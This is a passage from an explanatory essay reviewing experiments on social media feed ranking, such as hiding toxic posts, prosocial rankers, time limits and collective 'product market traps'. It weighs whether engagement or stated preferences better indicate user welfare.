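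The election may also explain the advantage in enjoyment, which appeared only afterward. Bluesky's users lean left, and Donald Trump had just won, so many participants may have welcomed any feed with less politics. It would be useful to know whether the same feed is more enjoyable in an ordinary month.

### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the effect of hiding rude posts without notice. In 2022, they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. They told participants it could improve their social media pages but didn't mention toxicity.

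For two weeks, the extension only recorded what people saw and did. Then, for six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of them. A model scored every post, comment and reply from 0 to 1 by predicting what fraction of human raters would call it toxic. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, typically in about 0.4 seconds, and the next post moved up to fill the gap. It hid about 7% of the text items in these users' browsers, which made the average toxicity of what they saw 73% lower than in the comparison group.

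People used the platforms less when toxic posts were removed, even though the raters' definition of "toxic" included being likely to make someone leave a discussion. A combined measure of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. The number of advertisements people saw fell by 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue against the explanation that any change to a feed built for engagement will reduce engagement. They point to another large Facebook experiment, in which showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources didn't affect time spent. They also found that the mix of topics stayed about the same. However, the extension removed some harmless material. When it hid a toxic reply in a Twitter thread, for example, it also hid the replies that followed, because they wouldn't have made sense alone.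 Some people may have left sooner because they had less conversation to read.

Participants spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on 38 other websites that the researchers tracked, mainly other social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. If toxic posts had been keeping people on Facebook against their better judgement, hiding those posts should have freed some time for things they valued more. The extra time on Reddit doesn't look much like time spent on something they valued more. People might have gone there for the arguments they were missing, or just for something to read.

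### Clicking on posts that people would rather avoid

Lower engagement doesn't show whether these users were worse off, since someone may dislike toxic posts but be unable to resist reading the comments below them. To test whether people do this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 4,120 participants from Prolific.

The researchers varied how toxic the posts were, and whether the toxic ones contained hate without swearing or swearing without hate. Participants could click to see the comments below a post, which took time and earned them nothing. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click, compared with an average of about 34%. The researchers attribute this to curiosity.

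They then asked how much participants would need to be paid to read similar posts in a future task. A person who demands more money to read something presumably finds it less pleasant or less worthwhile, so the payment is an indirect measure of welfare. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but swearing made no significant difference. Compared with milder counterparts, people found the hateful post less entertaining and the post with swearing more entertaining.

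The experiment provides some of the most direct evidence that engagement and welfare conflict for hateful posts, because it measured both clicks and a price, but this evidence is still only suggestive. It found no clear conflict for swearing. A platform that removed everything a toxicity model flagged would therefore remove some posts that users enjoy along with those they would rather avoid.

Curiosity also differs from impulse. Someone might open the comments below a hateful post to check whether anyone has answered it, and be glad to find that several people have. The experiment's main outcomes were clicks and payments, which don't measure whether people later regretted clicking. The experiment is better evidence for claim 1, that people engage with things they say they don't want, than for claim 2, that they do so automatically.

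### Five feeds designed to do good

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested feeds that mostly showed more content considered good, instead of only removing bad content. They chose three ranking methods through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the methods to people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The final sample had 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking.

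| Feed | What it changed |
| --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives depart from type |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
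| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

On average across the five feeds, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, a net loss of about 15 seconds a day. Diverse Approval was the only feed that reduced time spent on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why the platforms differed.

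The increase on X shows that less engagement-driven content doesn't always reduce use of a platform. Stray and colleagues take it as a sign that X's ranking wasn't achieving the best available combination of benefits to society and the business. That would fit the explanation that the weights were badly chosen, which also applied to the platforms' survey tests.

But longer use of X did not come with a better reported experience. The researchers asked four questions about people's experiences on social media in the previous two weeks and combined the answers into an index. Across all five feeds, the index fell by 0.038 SD, enough to move a person in the middle of a group of 100 down by about one and a half places. The researchers detected no effect on answers to the single questions that the extension inserted into people's feeds each week, or on the measures of well-being.

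Two feeds accounted for most of the decline. Add News lowered the index by 0.068 SD and Challenging Stereotypes by 0.064 SD, while the feed that moved insults down had no significant effect. If the pooled figure is roughly an average weighted by the number of users, the other three feeds lowered it by about 0.02 SD on average. No group of users was clearly happier with what the researchers had chosen.

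### Why removing engagement-driven posts may not please users

These results suggest that people won't necessarily like a feed better just because it relies less on engagement. The effect on users depends on what replaces the posts the feed leaves out. Someone who sees fewer jibes at cyclists might instead see a holiday photo, a report on road deaths, or a senator from the other party saying something unexpected.

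Predicted engagement also partly reflects what people enjoy, as the platforms' survey tests suggested. When researchers replace posts that a platform expected someone to like, they will remove some that she would have liked. Stray and colleagues suggest that Add News and Challenging Stereotypes may have displaced content that users valued, because both feeds added posts from accounts those users didn't follow. This can't be the whole explanation, since Diverse Approval also replaced political posts but wasn't one of the two feeds that drove the decline.

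News can also be unpleasant to read, and these feeds weren't designed to be pleasant. Four of the five were meant to reduce hostility between political parties, and on average the feeds did so slightly, by 0.027 SD on the study's main index. Someone who read more about the other side might approve of that change and still report a worse two weeks. An index of experience can't show whether they approved.

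The team also suggests a more ordinary reason: it had no real chance to test the feeds on users and improve them first. Commercial feeds have been through thousands of rounds of testing. If a company spent a year refining Add News, users might like it much more.

The decline in users' experience was too small, and too concentrated in two feeds, to show the opposite, that people generally prefer whatever engagement selects. The feed that ranked insults and outrage lower did not significantly worsen users' experience. Together with the enjoyment reported on Bluesky, this suggests that platforms can reduce hostility without making feeds less pleasant.

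### Moods and well-being

Ranking changes how people feel while using a feed more readily than it changes their broader well-being. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank participants' X feeds for ten days, so that some saw fewer posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility between parties and others saw more.

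When people saw fewer hostile posts, their ratings of anger while using the feed fell by about 5 points and their ratings of sadness by about 4. When they saw more, both rose by similar amounts. Ratings of calm and excitement did not change. The differences in emotion were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. The changes to the feed also had no measurable effect on how many times a day people visited X.

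Milli and colleagues also found emotional differences when they asked about individual tweets. Broad surveys, including Facebook's own, have rarely detected an effect of ranking. Iyer and Schroeder attribute this to the many other influences on people's lives. They recommend also asking about particular experiences with content, because these may add up over time. If they are right, finding no effect on well-being is weak evidence that ranking is harmless.

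Browser experiments also change only a small part of what people see. If someone spends thirty minutes a day on these platforms, ten of them on a desktop computer, and the extension changes a fifth of the posts she sees there, it affects about two minutes of her day. A noticeable effect on her life satisfaction would be surprising. Limited exposure is a weaker explanation for the results of Gauthier and colleagues, who found no detectable effect on well-being after seven weeks even though participants had agreed to use their assigned feed whenever they opened X.

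A change across a whole platform could have larger effects than any of these experiments, because other people's behaviour would change too. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic text, the average toxicity of what participants themselves wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If every user had the same filter, there would be less abuse to hide. But a universal filter might also reduce use further, and nobody has yet measured whether it would make users happier.

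The table compares the six experiments. Unless it says otherwise, the changes are relative to the platform's normal feed.

| Study | Users and length | Change to the feed | Content | Use | Reported experience | Well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram; three months | Chronological order | Less incivility on Facebook, more untrustworthy sources on both | Time down about 21% | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome |
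| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X; seven weeks | Algorithm switched on or off | More entertainment and less news with the algorithm | Engagement up 0.14 SD when on; no significant change when off | Not a main outcome | No significant change |
| Brady and colleagues | About 2,000 on Bluesky; eight weeks | Engagement-based, chronological or diversified | Outrage and politics up 37% to 80% with engagement ranking, compared with chronological | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | Diversified feed more enjoyable than engagement-based after the election | Not a main outcome |
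| Piccardi and colleagues | X users; ten days | Hostile political posts moved down or up | Fewer or more hostile posts | No significant change in daily visits | Anger and sadness fell or rose with hostile posts | No lasting emotional effect |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 742 on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube; six weeks | Toxic text hidden | Average toxicity down 73% | Engagement down 0.054 SD | In a separate experiment, hateful posts less entertaining and posts with swearing more so | In the same separate experiment, a possible loss from hateful posts only |
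| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X; up to six months | Five "prosocial" rankings | More constructive, surprising or news content, depending on the feed | Slightly down on Facebook and Reddit, slightly up on X | Down 0.038 SD | No significant change |

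## Evidence from time limits, payments and regret

People give up nothing when they tell a survey that they spend too long on social media, and even Khambatta and colleagues' question about payment was hypothetical. Economists therefore look for choices in which people give something up. If the nurse who watches car-park arguments sets a limit that will lock her out of the app after twenty minutes, and then turns down an offer of money to remove it, she probably does want to watch less.

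A binding limit is also informative because it only removes options. Someone whose viewing always matched her wishes would have no use for one, since she could just stop. A person who wants a limit expects to watch more in the evening than she would have chosen that morning. Her limit and her viewing are both revealed preferences, and they conflict. Economists usually treat the choice made in advance as the better guide. That assumption is contestable, and Kleinberg and colleagues make much the same one about the reflective self.

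### Paying people to use less, and letting them set limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used a randomised experiment to separate self-control problems from habit. They define a self-control problem as using an app more than one would have chosen in advance. Habit means that use today increases demand later. Whether people are addicted to these apps is a separate question from whether they spend more time on them than they want to.

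The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

For three weeks, a random quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these six apps. They learned of the payment three weeks before it began. Separately, a random 60% could set daily time limits for any app on their phones. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. A further random draw determined whether people who reached a limit could override it at once, after a wait of up to 20 minutes, or not at all. Nobody earned anything for setting a limit.

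| | Change in daily use of the six apps |
| --- | --- |
| Payment announced but not yet in force | −5 minutes |
| Payment in force | −56 minutes |
| First three weeks after the payment ended | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |
| Limits available (average over 12 weeks) | −22 minutes |

The third and fourth rows are the evidence for habit, because participants still used the apps less than the comparison group when they no longer had a financial reason to hold back. Habit alone isn't evidence of a problem. Someone may look at a football forum every evening because she did so all last year, and be happy with that. Allcott and colleagues also point out that the lasting effect could come from friendships that lapsed online while people were away.

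The limits isolate self-control because they left the apps and their price unchanged and only let people restrict their own later use. In the last three weeks, 78% of those with access still had limits strict enough to have reduced their earlier use. The researchers also asked them to choose between keeping the limit function for three weeks and taking various sums of money. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it, and 58% were willing to give up at least some money. These choices would take effect for only a few randomly selected people, so participants had less incentive to answer carefully than in an ordinary purchase.

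Participants may have set limits partly because the surveys walked them through the process and encouraged them to match their limits to their ideal screen time. Before the study, only about 5% of the people who completed the first survey used another app to limit their phone use. Allcott and colleagues expect that the function would have had a smaller effect without the surveys' guidance. But politeness to researchers is a poor explanation for limits that people kept for 12 weeks, including six after the final survey.

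People also predicted their own use fairly accurately. Participants with neither the payment nor the limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. This is close to the two-system model's assumption that people know how their visits tend to go.

### How 22 minutes became 31%

The limits reduced use by 16%. The study's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, is a model estimate derived in three steps.

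1. The payment of $2.50 an hour reduced daily use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours. If demand follows a straight line, it takes a price of about $2.68 an hour to reduce use by one hour a day.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes. A price of $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect (24.3/60 × 2.68), so the model treats temptation as an extra pull worth $1.09 an hour.
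3. Using the apps less now reduces demand later. From what happened after the payment ended, the researchers estimate that cutting one minute a day for three weeks leads to a cut of about 0.34 minutes in the next three weeks and 0.10 in the three after that. If the initial cut of 24 minutes continues indefinitely, this feedback roughly doubles it to 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153.

The third step is hard to reconcile with the experiment's own data. If these estimates were right, the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 41 in the last three. Instead it shrank slightly, and was 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits and to prices. The 16% deserves more confidence than the 31%, which is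 a projection rather than a measurement.

The true figure may be above 16%, because the calculation assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, but people often postponed the limits. Most of the researchers' alternative estimates were above 31%. Survey answers from the start of the study imply a figure between 16% and 31%. About 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount and almost nobody said too little, while those who said "too much" wanted to cut their use by 34% on average. That averages to a desired cut of about 20% across the whole sample, although the question covered all phone use and not just the six apps. In this study, at least, the survey and the more expensive experiment gave estimates of similar size.

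Participants also varied widely around the average. The researchers used each person's chosen limits to estimate the effect of temptation, which was less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. The sample wasn't representative, and the study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before.

In the model, app use would fall by 75 minutes a day, about half, if habit had no effect. However, part of that habit may reflect useful learning, such as finding good accounts to follow.

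Overuse on this scale could cost people little, because they would cut the last minutes of a session, and many of those are almost worth having. Allcott and colleagues multiply 24.3 minutes a day by $1.09 an hour and halve the result, which gives a loss of about 22 cents a day. Over three weeks that is $4.62, close to the $4.20 that people gave up to keep the limits. The calculation leaves out any long-term benefit or harm, which the experiment couldn't measure.

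The survey results are also modest. People with access to limits reported less mindless use and were more positive about how their phones affected their lives, but their well-being rose by only 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance. About half the time they saved on the six apps went to other apps on the same phone.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

Time limits address a conflict within one person, but people can also use an app they would rather not have because everyone around them is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* by asking American college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram in different circumstances.

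The students said whether they would deactivate an account for four weeks in return for various sums. The researchers told them that a computer would draw an offer and that their answers could decide whether they received it, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The first set of questions was about quitting alone. For the second, the students imagined that the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to quit for money. For the third, they said whether they wanted every participating student, themselves included, to quit together, and what they would pay or need to be paid for that.

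| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quitting alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quitting after others have also had an offer | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The sums in the first and last rows are consistent because they compare using TikTok with different alternatives. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student whose valuations match the TikTok averages. She would pay $24 for everyone, including her, to stop using it, so using TikTok while everyone else does is worth −$24. She would need $55 to stop alone, so being the only one without it is worth −$79. Using TikTok is therefore her best choice as long as the others stay. A platform that counts her visits, or an economist who measures only the $55, would conclude that TikTok makes her better off.

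Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap" and stress that it can arise among people with perfect self-control. The design supports this, because the student's account is closed for four weeks whether she quits alone or with everyone else, so either arrangement would help someone who wanted to be stopped. The gap between the two sums therefore comes mainly from what other people are doing. Other people's use is a separate reason why heavy use can overstate welfare, and it would remain even if every tap and minute of viewing were deliberate.

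Impulse may still explain some of the use. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they were still on it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users. But 33% of the TikTok group and 11% of the Instagram group described something like addiction or a lack of self-control.

Students might also have been expressing a general dislike of phones or technology companies, so the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. The average value of everyone having map apps was clearly positive, but it was lower than the value of having them alone, which suggests that there is some general dislike. Only 5% of respondents preferred a world without map apps.

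The study's dollar estimates are less solid than its argument. Averages hide a split among Instagram users, 46% of whom would pay for a collective shutdown, while the median user would have needed about $10 to accept one. The study also gives no firm basis for saying which app is the bigger trap, because the ranking depends on the question. More TikTok users than Instagram users would pay for everyone to quit (60% versus 46%), but fewer said they would rather live in a world without the platform (33% versus 57%). Both answers could be sincere, since the payment question covered only a month without the app on one campus.

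The collective shutdown never took place. Bursztyn and colleagues had made it conditional on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, but the survey company's panel contained an average of 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of success at 45% on average. The researchers concede that the design came close to deception. Students who thought the shutdown more likely didn't value the platforms any more highly, which is somewhat reassuring. The sample was also selective, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% wanted a world without the platform, a smaller share than among participants.

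User growth can mislead in the same way as rising engagement. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that the first people to join a platform usually benefit from it, because there are few others there to miss out on, but that as it grows, more of the newcomers join because staying away has become unpleasant. Closing one platform would not necessarily free them from this pressure. In an experiment about a proposed American ban on TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025) that people valued other social apps considerably more if everyone lost TikTok than if they alone left it.

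Better ranking might do little about a trap of this kind. Suppose a new ranker showed each student exactly the posts she endorsed, such as plans for Friday's party and photos of the last one. Each student's feed would improve, but being without the app could become more painful, which might keep more people using it even though they wish it didn't exist.

### The features people regret

The main limitation of all this evidence is that it concerns total use. Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open but not what people saw in it, and a student who deactivates Instagram loses her sister's messages as well as strangers' clips. Knowing that somebody wants to spend 20% less time on an app isn't enough to determine which posts a ranking system should remove, because that person might want to see the same posts but stop sooner.

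Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not Regret*, went one level below the whole app. For a week, they logged which features 29 Android users opened in Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. Short surveys during the week asked about regret, and interviews afterwards explored the reasons. The researchers describe three patterns:

- Features built on followed accounts, such as Instagram Stories, encouraged habitual checking, and people quickly ran out of anything rewarding to see.
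- Recommendations placed next to something useful drew people away from what they had come to do. Instagram's suggested posts, for example, sit beside its search function.
- Recommendations of very short items, such as Facebook's Watch videos, kept people going for "just a bit more".

Only the third pattern closely resembles the critics' picture of a user who can't stop, or the overrun in the two-system model. The second depends largely on layout. Someone who opens Instagram to find a restaurant's address and leaves fifteen minutes later might not have been distracted if the search page had contained nothing else, regardless of which posts the ranker selected.

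The first pattern complicates the common proposal to return feeds to posts from followed accounts. People also regretted checking those posts, because they kept looking when there was little new. Facebook's News Feed, which Cho and colleagues put in this group, is ranked, so the finding doesn't apply directly to a reverse-chronological feed. But such a feed also rewards frequent checking, since the newest post is always at the top.

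Regret also depended on what else people could have been doing, which is consistent with Anwar and colleagues' model. Participants weighed what a feature gave them, such as news or contact with friends, against what they might have gained from doing something else, such as work. More recent research on phone use suggests that people regret unplanned use the most. A ranker that learned which videos people regret on average would miss the effects of people's alternatives and intentions, because these are not properties of the video.

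The study had 29 participants and lasted one week, so it is better suited to identifying kinds of regret than to measuring how common each one is. A time limit on Instagram restricts messages and suggested posts alike, but these results would justify designers in restricting only the suggested posts.

### Paying for a better recommender

If people know what they want from a feed, a platform could let them choose between ranking algorithms and treat their choices as evidence of what serves them. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested how well people make this choice when the experimenter knows the right answer.

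The items in the experiment were lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with different probabilities. Schleef first measured each participant's attitude to risk to calculate how much each lottery should be worth to them. Participants then chose from ranked lists of ten lotteries. One algorithm ranked the lotteries in the order that best suited the participant. The other represented a self-interested platform and favoured lotteries that the participant would like but that cost little to provide. Participants spent ten rounds with each algorithm and knew them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

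When the 284 people in the final sample used the platform's algorithm, they chose lotteries with an expected payout about 70 cents below the roughly $6 expected with the better algorithm. They also seem to have noticed that the platform's ranking was less useful, since they chose its top item 21% of the time, compared with 45% for the better algorithm.

Schleef then gave each participant $1 and a slider that set the chance of getting each algorithm for ten more rounds. Leaving it at 50% was free, and each percentage point in either direction cost 2 cents. On average, people paid 14 cents for the better algorithm, counting payments for the worse one as negative.

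Participants spent little of their dollar on the better algorithm, but in money terms they overpaid. The better algorithm was worth 70 cents more than the other, so spending the whole dollar to raise the chance of getting it from 50% to 100% would have gained them 35 cents. The average payment of 14 cents bought 7 percentage points, worth about 5 cents. Because the slider was a bad deal for every participant, the experiment couldn't have shown that people pay too little for the better algorithm. They may have been paying for a list that was less tiring to use, although they took about 18 seconds per choice with both algorithms.

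In the experiment, participants' payments had little to do with how much they benefited. Together, a participant's own gain from the better algorithm, any time it saved and the order in which the two algorithms appeared explained only about 3% of the variation in payments. Participants who were close to risk-neutral had the most to gain, but the most risk-seeking group paid the most, nearly 40 cents on average. That group was small, so its average is imprecise.

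On average, people could apparently tell which recommender was better, but they had little idea how much better it was for them. If this is also true of feeds, the number of users who switch to a new ranker, or the fee they accept for it, would be a poor measure of how much they gain.

Schleef expects the problem to be worse outside the laboratory, where items differ in many more ways than three probabilities. A feed also rarely gives people anything as clear as a payout to judge by. On the other hand, participants had only ten rounds with each algorithm and no explanation of either, while people who have used an app for years have had far longer to learn how it affects them.

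## Whether stated preferences are a better guide to welfare

Schleef's participants could tell which recommender served them better but misjudged by how much, and people may be no better at judging what a different feed would do for them. Critics of engagement-based ranking often go straight from "people say they want something else" to "they would be better off with it". Written out, that step needs three premises:

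1. Survey answers report what people endorse.
2. When a fast choice conflicts with a survey answer, the fast choice is the one people don't endorse.
3. People are better off with what they endorse.

The premises can fail for some users and posts, as long as they hold often enough to make survey answers better evidence of welfare than engagement is.

### What a survey answer reports

A man who says in a survey that he doesn't want more celebrity gossip clips may mean it. He may also want to look sensible to whoever reads the answer, which psychologists call social desirability bias. He may not have considered what would replace the clips, since answering doesn't require him to give anything up. Or he may be describing the person he would like to be.

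These problems have different remedies. People should care less about looking good when they answer in private, so a survey inside an app is probably less affected than Agan and colleagues' audit, where people rated friends' posts in front of an assistant. Attaching a real cost to an answer should make people think harder, although in the study of time limits, the costly choices and the free survey answers implied roughly similar amounts of overuse. Aspiration is harder to remove because people can be sincere about it and even pay for it, as some gym members do when they buy a flat-fee contract that costs them more than paying per visit would.

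Film rentals show how far people's viewing can diverge from what they aspire to watch. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-post subscription service. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted to see, paid a flat monthly fee to hold three discs at a time, and could keep each disc as long as they liked. They added films to the list for future viewing, then chose which of the discs at home to watch that evening. Listing a film was a stated preference that carried a small penalty if the film went unwatched, because the disc took up one of the three places.

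The researchers had American volunteers rate 500 films on two scales, one for long-term value ("should") and one for immediate appeal ("want"). They used the films' characteristics to estimate a "should minus want" score for every film in the company's catalogue. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, had the highest score, and *Alien vs. Predator* had one of the lowest.

Across 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers, people kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation increase in its score. By this estimate, the same customer would keep the war documentary a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films rented consecutively. Customers returned the second film before the first in 13.3% of pairs where the more improving film was rented first, and in 11.3% of pairs where it was rented second.

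Customers' behaviour therefore departed from their plans in the direction critics would expect, but not by much. If 11.3% is the ordinary rate at which people change their minds, only about one in seven of the reversals in the other group needs another explanation. The true effect may be larger, because some customers must have finished the first film before the second arrived. The scores also came from strangers, who may have disagreed with the customers about which films were good for the viewer.

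When a customer orders a documentary and keeps putting off watching it, it isn't clear which choice, if either, was a mistake. He might have really wanted to see it and been wrong to delay, or he might have ordered a film he was never going to enjoy. He might also have made no mistake, and kept the documentary for an evening when he was in the mood for it.

When Milkman and colleagues asked 121 people who had rented DVDs why they had returned films out of order, 64.5% said the "want" film was more appealing when the time came, and 31.4% said they were keeping the "should" film until they were in the mood. The researchers count the first answer as procrastination, but someone with no regrets could also give it.

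Their better evidence is that the pattern weakened as customers gained experience. For a customer one standard deviation above average in experience, the 2% difference in holding time falls to about 1.3%. The researchers argue that people wouldn't learn to stop doing something sensible. But customers could have learned to predict their moods, or to send worthy films back unwatched, which the records can't show. On the other hand, if experienced customers had come to see the list as the mistake, we might expect them to order fewer worthy films, and they didn't. On balance, this weakly supports trusting the list over what customers chose to watch that evening.

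Impulsive and endorsed choices are harder to tell apart on a social feed, because the feed doesn't keep skipped items available for later. If someone skips a documentary because she is tired, the platform records a lack of interest, and she may never see it again. A "save for later" button would capture some of her interest, but people also save things they will never go back to.

Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about a particular post or about content in general. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje and colleagues surveyed a sample of 511 Americans representative by age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents thought that divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't, and that accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but usually didn't. Most participants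 shared these views, which varied little with their politics or social media use.

This consensus is good evidence of what people want from platforms as public institutions, but weaker evidence of what would make their own feeds better for them, because it concerns everyone's feed, as did Facebook's question about what was "bad for the world". Categories such as misinformation also build in a judgement. Hardly anyone would say that misinformation should spread, but people disagree about which posts are misinformation.

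People are less strict about particular posts than about divisive content in general. In Milli and colleagues' audit, a feed built from users' answers about individual tweets kept most of the attacks on political opponents. Someone can sincerely say that divisive content shouldn't spread and also that she wants more tweets like a divisive one she has just seen. A platform that follows one answer will override the other, so the advice to rank by stated preference is incomplete until someone decides which question to ask users.

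### Whether fast choices are the unendorsed ones

When a survey answer and a click conflict, critics usually discount the click because it was automatic. This assumes that choices come in two types, a fast type that we can't control and a slow type that we endorse. In *The Insidious Number Two*, the psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that these two types don't exist. Psychologists commonly classify mental processes by whether they are conscious, intentional, controllable and low in effort, and treat these four features as a group. Melnikoff and Bargh say that nobody has shown that the features go together, and that there are good reasons to think they don't.

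Mixed cases are easy to find on social media. Someone can block a spammer in half a second and fully intend it. The newsletter writer who replied on Threads took longer and still regretted it. A platform couldn't infer from how long an action took whether the person meant it or could have stopped. Endorsement isn't one of the four features, so linking it to speed requires separate evidence.

In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh answer five defenders of two-type theories, who had replied that such a theory doesn't need all the features to occur together and could rest on a single distinction. Two of the defenders, Evans and Stanovich, had proposed in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) that fast, autonomous processes produce a default response, which stands unless reasoning intervenes. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that a distinction unrelated to anything else doesn't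 help predict anything. They also quote the defenders' papers, several of which describe fast processes as effortless and slow ones as demanding.

Critics of engagement signals can accept much of this and still make a weaker claim, that people disown fast choices more often than slow ones. If so, fast signals would be worse evidence on average. That wouldn't show that any particular fast choice was a mistake, and a small difference would justify only a small correction.

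Suppose a platform records 900 fast actions and 100 slow ones, and that people would disown 30% of the fast ones and 20% of the slow ones. Fast actions would then account for 270 of the 290 disowned actions, but also for 630 of the 710 endorsed ones. A platform that ignored fast actions would discard more than two endorsed actions for every disowned one.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The closest evidence comes from Agan and colleagues' experiments on rushed choices and from replies on X, and it is mixed.

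People may also endorse acting without a plan. Behavioural economists sometimes describe a person as a Planner, who sets long-term goals, and a Doer, who acts in the moment, and assume that people side with the Planner. In *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously*, Grubiak, Isoni, Sugden and colleagues examined that assumption. They contrasted self-control with spontaneity, or leaving oneself room to respond to situations as they arise. According to a University of East Anglia summary, the researchers think that people may also value spontaneity and see nothing wrong with being relaxed about their resolutions. Sugden concluded that people often may not want help with self-control.

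The study, which wasn't about social media, suggests another way to understand the nurse who watches car-park arguments after a late shift. She might wish she had skipped some of the clips and still want half an hour without having to decide anything. A feed that held her to her plans would take away that break from deciding.

### From endorsement to welfare

Suppose now that the nurse's survey answers are sincere and well considered. Every morning she would choose a documentary for the evening, and every evening she chooses the clips. Economists who infer welfare from choices need a rule for such cases. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious one:

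*x* is unambiguously chosen over *y* if the person never chooses *y* in any relevant situation where *x* is available.

If the nurse would choose either the documentary or the clips over a mattress advertisement at any hour, both rank above the advertisement. The rule doesn't rank the documentary against the clips, because she chooses the documentary at some hours and the clips at others. Bernheim and Rangel call the time of day an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that affects what she picks but that an outside planner wouldn't count as part of what she gets.

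One could argue that the morning choice is the better guide because temptation isn't distorting it. One could also argue for the evening choice, because people only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them and tend to overthink it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel say that we can't tell from choices alone which view is right.

Asking the nurse which of her choices to respect wouldn't give a neutral answer. She would have to answer before the evening's temptation, so her answer would be another choice made in advance. It therefore can't neutrally settle whether to respect her advance choices or the ones she makes in the moment. The same objection applies to a survey about someone's ideal feed and to a time limit set in advance.

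Bernheim and Rangel analyse a standard model in which people give extra weight to the present. If the analyst counts only decisions that fix a whole plan at once, the best plan is the one the person would choose at the start, so a plan made in the morning takes priority over choices made later in the day. This is partly because evidence is missing. People can't choose the past, so their later choices can't reveal how they would have liked the earlier hours to go.

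The framework also allows an analyst to disregard a choice if the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit. A click on a misleading headline is a mistake of this kind. The nurse's viewing probably isn't, because she knows what a car-park clip contains. Bernheim and Rangel have argued elsewhere that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward when users encounter cues associated with the drug, so choices made near those cues deserve less weight. Extending the argument to feeds would require evidence that autoplay or notifications also distort what people expect.

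Surveys have a useful but limited role in Bernheim and Rangel's framework. They would accept a person's report that she had misunderstood something as grounds for setting a choice aside, but they don't allow other evidence to replace choices altogether. A user who says "I thought this video would show the whole recipe" has identified a mistake, but one who says "I'd like to be someone who watches documentaries" has not.

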